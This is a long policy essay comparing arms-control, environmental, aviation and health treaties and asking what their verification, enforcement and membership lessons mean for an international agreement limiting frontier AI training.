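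In June 2025 Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including some that IAEA inspectors had been visiting, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. Intelligence services had known about the main sites for years, so the inspectors can't have made much difference to the targeting. But other governments could reasonably conclude that accepting inspectors doesn't protect a country from attack.

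Inspectors can detect cheating, but they can't make other states act on it. In 1992, samples taken by inspectors in North Korea indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but changed its mind just before the notice expired. It left for good in 2003, though many states do not recognise the withdrawal, and tested a bomb in 2006. Confronting North Korea was dangerous because its artillery could devastate Seoul, and its neighbours disagreed about how hard to press it. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state which detects cheating will respond, but better detection is of little use if the state is afraid to.

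### American and Russian missiles

The US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces in 1964 but agreed on limits in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which by then allowed each side to count the other's missile silos. As with battleships, neither side had to admit the other's inspectors.

Mid-range missiles on trucks were harder to limit because they could move at night. In the early 1980s the US demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet government refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors walk around US weapons factories.

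The negotiators reached agreement by limiting what inspectors could learn. Americans would watch only one missile factory, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to suspect that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated almost 2,700 missiles. The US withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that violated the treaty, an accusation Russia denied.

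The last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia was New START, signed in 2010. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and did not resume. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine. It promised to respect the limits but stopped supplying data, according to NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats.

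In September 2025 the Russian government offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not formally reply, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. In a January interview he said, "If it expires, it expires" (The Moscow Times, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Hours later the Pentagon said the two countries would resume high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021.

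Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. On 19 November he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no negotiations on cuts. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control treaties, objects in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 and have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results.

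Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* gives estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the US and Russia. The Chinese government says the other two should make large cuts before it accepts limits. The Arms Control Association wants all five official nuclear powers to freeze their forces now, as a step towards cuts. A freeze would keep China far behind, much as the naval ratio kept Japan behind. But a common ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China expand a great deal, which the US would be unlikely to consider a success.

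New START ended because relations between the United States and Russia collapsed over Ukraine and because the United States had begun to worry about China. Fear of inspectors doesn't explain it, since both countries had accepted inspections for years and knew what the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman's account is therefore better at explaining which agreements states make than how long they last.

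Researchers also disagree about what states want from such agreements. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal 2020) credits verified, legally binding treaties with helping the superpowers step back from nuclear war. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, though the end of the Cold War would probably have brought large cuts anyway. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance from challengers. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all of them in the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

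If governments often seek advantage, some arms races happen simply because one side thinks it can win, rather than because inspection is dangerous. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost, so it should still prefer a deal. Such a deal requires the weaker side to give up its chance of catching up, and China's position suggests that it is hard to find anything the weaker side would accept in return.

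### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties but no inspectors to check that they comply. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. The convention failed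 to restrain the Soviet Union, and the US had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent over six years negotiating inspections, but the US rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and would put the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence research at risk. Biological weapons are very close to the case where no level of inspection is acceptable. A small laboratory can quickly grow a dangerous germ with equipment that also makes vaccines, so inspectors would need to go almost everywhere, and many of those places would have secrets worth stealing.

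The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has much stronger checks. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. A host can cover equipment unrelated to the treaty, which protects its secrets much as the sensor at the missile factory did. The members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the US destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

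Chemical weapons were easier to control than biological ones. An army needs gas by the tonne, which requires large factories and stores, and many generals had come to doubt that it was worth the trouble. The chemical industry supported the treaty, and by 1993 the INF Treaty had shown that rivals could accept inspections. Because all these factors favoured the chemical treaty, comparing the two conventions doesn't show how much the danger of inspection mattered by itself.

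The convention failed in Syria. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the US threatened air strikes. Syria joined the convention within weeks and gave up the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared, but it had not declared everything. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a Security Council resolution to extend the investigators' mandate. The US and its allies bombed Syrian sites in 2017 and 2018, but outside the treaty. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights in the OPCW.

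Baruch wanted to remove the veto because he foresaw this kind of protection. The MIRI draft would restore the veto, since the US and China could each block an inspection of itself or a finding against itself.

NIPP (2026), a publication of the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to keep the agreement alive. As a result, it argues, the US stays bound after its opponents have stopped complying. The argument has some merit, but the US did leave the INF Treaty, and it responded to Russia's suspension of New START with its own countermeasures. However, leaving the INF Treaty also freed Russia from its limits, and a country that can respond to cheating only by abandoning the treaty will often hesitate to respond.

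Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are only a handful of cases, so broader comparisons have to come from statistical studies of treaties. The trade-off they describe explains the battleships, the satellites, the missile factory and the contrast between atomic plants and germ laboratories reasonably well. It explains much less about North Korea, Syria or the end of New START, where other governments had most of the evidence they needed.

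### How far does the comparison with AI go?

People who propose AI treaties usually have nuclear weapons in mind, and some differences between the two matter more than others.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Who develops it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | In separate products, such as electricity | In the same models that could be dangerous |
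| What a thief gets | Designs that still need years of industrial work | A finished model that needs only chips to run |
| Agreement about the danger | Wide after Hiroshima | Weak |

The comparison is strongest for scarce inputs. Several of the works that Hatz reviews propose controlling chips as the IAEA controls nuclear material, because few factories can make either. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear treaties if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

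A large data centre is like a battleship, since satellites can see it and it takes months to build. A hidden cluster of a thousand chips is more like an aircraft factory in the 1920s. Inspectors would need access to ordinary commercial buildings to find it. To be sure what declared chips were doing, they might have to look inside computers that hold a company's models or an army's plans.

The sensor at the missile factory suggests a way round this. If a device could show how much computing a group of chips had done to train a model, without revealing the model itself, a government could open its data centres at much less risk. One author in Hatz's review similarly concludes from the INF Treaty that future agreements will depend on telling permitted AI systems from restricted ones.

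Two provisions of the MIRI draft partly conflict. Every member would have to declare where its chips are, but other members could bomb a data centre as a last resort. Satellites already show the largest sites, but a declaration would also reveal smaller and military ones. A government that feared attack would have a strong reason to leave some sites off the list even if it had no plan to build superintelligence, and other governments might take the gaps as evidence of a secret programme, as American officials did with the gaps in Saddam's weapons declarations.

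Sharing safety methods has a similar problem. Jeffrey Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. He finds that sharing complicated safety technology requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which risks giving away sensitive information. A method for controlling AI would be hard to share if it depended on the details of a company's best model, but a published method would be easy to share.

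Nuclear weapons also threatened a catastrophe that both sides would share, as losing control of AI would. But leaders in 1945 had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions need a crisis, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the modern taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. Zaidi and Dafoe write that from 1944 to 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. A frightening but limited AI accident might make governments similarly receptive, but waiting for one is a poor strategy if the first serious accident could leave no chance to respond.

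The private ownership of AI sets it apart from weapons less than it seems to, because governments can regulate companies and have long inspected private chemical plants. Its commercial value is a larger difference, because a strict cap on training would also take away the peaceful uses of future models, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept their fertiliser and drug factories. The nearest nuclear precedent for giving up that much is the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted.

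The largest difference is that software can be copied. Soviet spies stole detailed information about the first American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, and it did not test a copy until 1949. Someone who stole the weights of a finished AI model could start using it the same day. Toby Ord, in a study that Hatz reviews, concludes from the Soviet espionage that even wartime secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind. When inspectors watched American and Soviet crews destroy missiles in the late 1980s, both sides could be fairly sure that those missiles were gone. No inspector could confirm that every copy of a leaked model had been deleted, so an AI treaty would have to prevent the most dangerous models from being built.

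## Do treaties change what states do?

Weapons agreements are too few, and too different from one another, to show whether treaties in general work. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked at many kinds of treaty together. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured what a treaty had achieved. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with one of the researchers in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

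Researchers found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. In the other five fields they studied (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), they found no significant effect, and some treaties may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour afterwards. Two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, since they face few consequences for breaking them.

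Trade treaties probably do better because a country that breaks one soon loses something. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, so each has an interest in whether the others comply. If one country raises its tariffs illegally, its partners can raise theirs. But if a government jails its critics, other governments lose nothing and can't usefully retaliate by jailing their own critics. A treaty limiting AI would be more like a trade treaty, because each side would care a great deal whether the other complied.

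Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signing, and Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports no effect from a treaty's entry into force. The attention surrounding a negotiation may therefore matter more than the legal obligation, which would weaken arguments that rest on binding rules.

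These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. There are over 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. To compare effects on outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, Hoffman and his team converted them into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error. A Z-statistic shows how clearly a study detected an effect but not how large it was. A treaty that almost every state joins within a few years is also hard to study this way, because few non-members remain for comparison.

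### When compliance means little

Some scholars of international law are more optimistic, because states mostly keep their treaties even where nobody punishes violations. They attribute most breaches to vague wording, weak administration or events that a government can't control, so they think help works better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but suggest that this may be because treaties demand little. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less after budget cuts but still makes few mistakes because it plays easier music. States also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one that they expect to break.

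Downs and his co-authors measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. The deeper the cut, the more a country gains by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefit. The other country can punish cheating by restoring high tariffs for a while. A 5% cut needs the threat of only two periods of punishment to hold, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A good record with shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence that states would keep a deep one without strong enforcement. An AI treaty that required companies to run tests they already run would probably have excellent compliance, but that would be little evidence of how states would respond to a strict cap on training.

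Statistical comparisons have a similar problem because states choose whether to join a treaty. Suppose 50 countries already follow a rule 90% of the time, and another 50 follow it 20% of the time. If only the first 50 sign a treaty with that rule, members will comply far more often than outsiders even if the treaty changes nothing.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can make not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for those that had not. But the countries that eventually signed had mostly changed their behaviour in advance. About four years before signing, the share that restricted payments dropped from 70% to 31%. After allowing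 for hidden differences between countries, von Stein concludes that the promise itself had little effect.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) disputes her statistical method and points out that a treaty can both attract willing countries and hold them to their commitments. The IMF is also a rather extreme case, since it encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Still, a treaty that mainly attracts the willing would be of limited use for AI, where the most reluctant developer may be the most dangerous.

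The finding about enforcement has the same problem. The statistics will understate how much penalties help if states add them mostly to demanding treaties, and overstate it if states accept penalties only for breaking commitments they already meant to keep.

### Why few countries join when a lot is at stake

Barrett, the economist who classified global public goods, has a theory about which treaties can last without a world government. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose again that ten countries can each spend 6 on a measure that benefits every country. The members of an agreement carry out the measure only if doing so leaves them better off as a group.

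If each measure gives every country a benefit of 2, the stable agreement has four members. Each receives 8 and pays 6. If one left, the other three would only break even, so they would stop taking the measure, and the country that left would lose its gain of 2. But a fifth country would pay 6 to add only 2 to its own benefit, so it stays out and receives 8 without paying. The table shows the results for smaller and larger benefits.

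| Benefit of each measure to every country | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain | Total gain if all ten joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 28 | 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 56 | 140 |
| 5 | 2 | 88 | 440 |

As the measure becomes more valuable, the agreement has fewer members and captures less of the possible gain, falling from 70% to 20%. This is because a few members then have enough reason to continue by themselves, so the others can safely leave the work to them. Countries can attract more members by asking less of each, so Barrett expects treaties to be either broad and shallow or narrow and deep.

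Barrett's theory is less discouraging for frontier AI than for climate change. If only the US and China could build dangerous systems, and neither would hold back alone, then neither could openly leave an agreement and still benefit from the other's restraint. Either could still cheat in secret, and the free riding Barrett describes would become a bigger problem as more countries became able to build such systems.

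Trade restrictions can change the result. Suppose each measure again brings every country 2, so a country that joins has a net loss of 4. Now let members refuse to trade with outsiders, and let each country lose 1 for every trading partner it is cut off from. If six others have joined, a seventh would lose 4 by joining and another 3 in trade with the three outsiders, for a total of 7. It would lose only 6 by staying out, so it stays out. If seven others have joined, a country loses 6 by joining and 7 by staying out, so it joins. Each later country has an even stronger reason to join, so once seven have joined, all ten do.

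Below the tipping point, early members would bear heavy costs for nothing. Negotiators can avoid this by having the treaty take effect only once enough countries have ratified it. The trade at stake must also be valuable enough that losing it would cost a country more than joining. If each lost partner cost only 0.4, a country would stay out even when the other nine had joined, because staying out would cost 3.6 and joining would cost 4.

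### How the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol both required a minimum number of ratifications and included a trade ban. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40%, far more than anyone had predicted. This "ozone hole" made the talks urgent, and governments signed the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

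The US had strong reasons to want an agreement. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, cutting its own would have brought the US benefits of about $1.4 trillion. So the US was willing to act whatever other countries did, unlike a country in a prisoner's dilemma.

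Industry's position changed as well. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long resisted regulation, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits. It expected that it could make substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American companies also feared that Congress would restrict them alone and leave their European competitors free to sell CFCs.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption. It took effect in January 1989. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later products containing them, such as refrigerators. The threat of an import ban was believable because the ban protected members' own interests. Without it, factories could have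 moved to non-member countries and sold CFCs back to members.

China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. They had caused little of the damage to the ozone layer and wanted affordable refrigerators. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, and China and India joined over the next two years. Poorer countries also got ten more years to meet each main target. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, a tiny fraction of the treaty's benefits to the United States alone.

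Halving CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer, so in 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. In 1992 rich countries brought their date forward to 1996. A two-thirds vote of the members can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers, but adding a new chemical requires each country to ratify an amendment. The tighter limits bind even members who voted against them. In 2016 members added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The US Senate approved that amendment in 2022 with votes from both parties, two years after Congress passed a law to phase the gases down.

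Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out over 99% of the production and use of the substances it covers, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. Scientists convened by the UN expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Atmospheric measurements can reveal violations of the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, whose production should have ended in 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen nearly to their earlier level. No comparable method would expose a hidden AI training run, because computation leaves no trace in the atmosphere.

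The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s were much like what countries would have chosen out of self-interest, without a treaty. That is plausible for the US and other early movers, but less so for countries that joined only after the members had offered them money and closed their markets to non-members. Without the protocol, China and India would most likely have built the large CFC industries they had planned.

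### Why climate treaties achieved less

The UN climate talks began with a general convention in 1992, as the ozone talks had in 1985, but the treaties that followed were very different.

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | A few replaceable chemicals | Greenhouse gases from most of the economy | The same |
| Targets | Binding, later for poorer countries | Binding, for rich countries only | Each country chooses its own and isn't legally bound to meet it |
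| Trade limits on outsiders | Yes | No | No |
| Help for poorer countries | Pays the agreed extra costs | Limited projects and funds | Larger sums, but no fixed share of the costs |
| Membership | Every UN member | Most countries, but not the US | Nearly every country, but the US has left twice |

The Kyoto Protocol would have cost the US $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits, according to the estimates in Sunstein's paper. Economists dispute such figures, and later estimates of climate damage tend to be higher. But even if the benefit were ten times as large, the US would have paid far more than it gained. In July 1997, five months before diplomats finished the protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no targets for developing countries. The US signed Kyoto but never ratified it.

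The Kyoto Protocol's penalties were also weak. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by leaving. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011. An amendment with a second round of targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the day that round ended. The countries that kept targets were mostly wealthy democracies that might well have cut their emissions anyway, which is the selection problem von Stein raised. Worldwide emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

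Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement because it requires much less. Members must publish a target, report on their progress and submit a new target every five years, but they decide how ambitious each target is and face no penalty for missing it. The US left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026 (*How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*). In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when states adopted the agreement. Some of this improvement comes from cheaper solar panels and batteries. It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed, though its targets encouraged governments to subsidise both.

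A member of a climate treaty can also lose business to countries outside it. A steelworks that pays for its emissions may close while a foreign one expands. Trade limits could prevent this, but almost every product takes energy to make, so customs officers would have to estimate the emissions behind each import. For the limits on CFCs, they only had to check a short list of chemicals and products. Advanced AI chips are more like CFCs here, since they are distinct products that few companies make.

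### Market access in aviation

Aviation safety also relies on access to foreign countries. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a UN agency sets minimum standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. A state may depart from many of these standards if it tells the agency. But if its requirements are less strict than the minimum, other states don't have to recognise its aircraft certificates and pilot licences.

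The US and the EU have enforced this condition by restricting access to their markets. Since 1992 the US has checked whether other governments supervise their airlines properly. If a government fails, its airlines can't add flights to the US. India failed in January 2014, hired more inspectors and passed again in April 2015. Mexico failed in 2021 and passed again more than two years later. The EU publishes a list of airlines banned from its airspace. Between 1968–1977 and 2018–2022, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings to one in 13.7 million, according to the statistician Arnold Barnett. Common standards deserve only part of the credit, because better aircraft and training explain much of the drop and airlines had their own reasons to avoid crashes.

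The same pressure failed when strong countries opposed the rule. In 2012 the EU tried to make foreign airlines pay for all the carbon emitted on their flights to or from Europe. China told its airlines not to comply, and the US passed a law that let its government bar American airlines from taking part. Within the year, the EU had suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents.

Making market access conditional on safety works in aviation because an international airline is worth little if it can't land abroad. Aviation is therefore a good model for the safety of AI products. But this approach gives regulators little control over a system that its developer never sells, which is also a limit of the EU's AI Act.

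### Restraint without a treaty

States have refrained from cloning people even though no worldwide treaty forbids it. In 2001, five years after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, France and Germany proposed a UN convention against human cloning. Almost every government supported a ban on cloning babies, but the US, Costa Rica and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research, which countries such as Britain allowed. The convention failed because negotiators tried to get this wider ban instead of settling for the narrow one. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a vague, non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. People drafting AI rules could make the same mistake by tying a limit on superintelligence to disputes over copyright or military drones.

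No one is known to have cloned a person since the declaration. Dozens of countries prohibit it, and a European treaty binds some of them. Scientists also consider it unethical and unsafe. But cloned babies offer a state no military advantage and little profit, so the declaration required hardly any sacrifice and was, by the standard of Downs and colleagues, very easy to comply with.

Voluntary rules have a poorer record where countries do stand to lose something. In 2010 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a code that discourages rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined four rich countries four years later. Most of the people interviewed reported no significant policy change as a direct result of the code.

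The pause on recombinant DNA research is a more impressive example, because the scientists who paused were giving up work they badly wanted to do. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, they agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the risk. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside. Some experiments remained off limits. In 1976, within 17 months of the conference, the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. AI companies don't depend on a public funder, so no agency could impose similar rules on them through grants.

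One determined person can still break such a norm. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him because the method could cause harmful changes that the girls might pass on to their own children, and because there were safer ways to prevent HIV. China had guidelines against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they carried no clear penalty. A few foreign scientists had known of his plans and hadn't stopped him.

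A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 countries banned heritable gene editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Norms and national laws therefore prevented a wave of imitators. The temptation may be growing, though. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

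He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment harmed at most three children and their descendants, so governments could tighten their laws afterwards. They might not get that chance if people lost control of a superintelligence.

### The Pandemic Agreement

States have recently tried to negotiate binding rules on pandemics, another danger that could be existential. In May 2025, after more than three years of talks, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement. It isn't in force, and countries can't sign it yet because they put off settling the hardest question.

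That question concerns an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the products companies make from them. Countries where a new disease appears would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return would get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Indonesia showed why this matters in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford.

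According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogens' genetic data. Poorer countries would then struggle to find out which company had used their data and owed them vaccines. Negotiators also disagree about the contracts that companies would have to sign with the WHO.

WHO members missed their first deadline for finishing the annex, May 2026, and extended it by a year. Countries can sign and ratify the agreement only when the annex is finished, according to a WHO statement reprinted in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, though WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports progress. Three more rounds will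 follow from January to March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The US left the WHO in January 2026 and won't ratify it any time soon.

Even after Covid killed millions of people, governments will have spent at least five years on a treaty that contains no sanctions, though Hoffman had urged negotiators to include enforcement. The exchange of samples for vaccines could partly replace enforcement, as reciprocity does in trade, because a country that got no vaccines could stop sending samples. But this works only if everyone can see who used which samples, and negotiators are stuck on that point.

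### Which conditions does AI meet?

Hoffman and the physician John-Arne Røttingen argued in 2015 that a global health treaty needs incentives for those with power to act, institutions that promote compliance, and groups that can press for it. The Montreal Protocol had all three, and together with aviation it suggests a more detailed list of what a treaty needs.

| Condition | Does frontier AI meet it? |
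|---|---|
| The leading states gain more from the rule than it costs them | Only if they think losing control is fairly likely, which their governments don't agree on |
| Users can switch to a substitute | Partly. They could keep today's models and specialised systems, but not get the benefits of stronger general ones |
| Few producers need to change | Yes, while training needs scarce chips and large data centres |
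| Outsiders lose something valuable | Yes for countries that import chips, hardly for the US, and less and less for China |
| Others can see violations | For large sites, but not reliably for hidden ones |
| Poorer countries get something for joining | Not yet, though members could offer money or access to AI |
| Members can tighten the rule quickly | Not yet, but a treaty could allow it |

Negotiators can create the last two conditions themselves. They could copy the Montreal Protocol's fund, and they could let a large majority of members lower a cap on AI training without a new round of ratification. The US and China might insist on a veto, which would make lowering the cap much slower.

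Trade penalties may work less well in an AI treaty than in earlier treaties. Finke notes that a good reputation is most valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and he is unsure that they would. A country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to produce most of what it now imports, and losing its trading partners would then do it little harm.

The interests of the leading states matter most. Chesterman describes climate change as a slow crisis on which action is difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement, while AI moves fast and has no such agreement. But scientific agreement wasn't enough to make the Kyoto Protocol attractive to the US. The US supported the Montreal Protocol because the expected benefits to Americans were about 170 times the cost. Restraint on AI could mean giving up enormous benefits if advanced systems would otherwise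 cure diseases and double incomes, so leaders would need to be very worried about the risks before they judged a treaty to be in their country's interest.

DuPont could support limits on CFCs because it expected to sell the chemicals that replaced them. AI companies don't yet have a comparable substitute to offer, which would be a superintelligence that people can control. If researchers learned how to build one, the companies would have far less to lose from a ban on superintelligence that people can't control.

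## Why is there no binding worldwide agreement on AI?

In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, scientists and other public figures asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). With a few weeks left, no such agreement is in sight. Governments have produced one treaty on AI and human rights, several declarations, and two UN bodies that cannot make rules.

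| Arrangement | Who has joined | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None |
| Council of Europe convention (May 2024) | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Binds those that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or Britain | None |
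| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | The dialogue is open to every UN member | No power to make rules |
| Delhi declaration (February 2026) | 88 countries, including the US | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 21 countries and the European Commission | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The US and China | None known |
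| Paris Call (November 2026) | Six countries and ten companies | None |

### One treaty, with large exemptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted a convention that requires its parties to make sure their use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the members negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the US and Japan, and any country may join.

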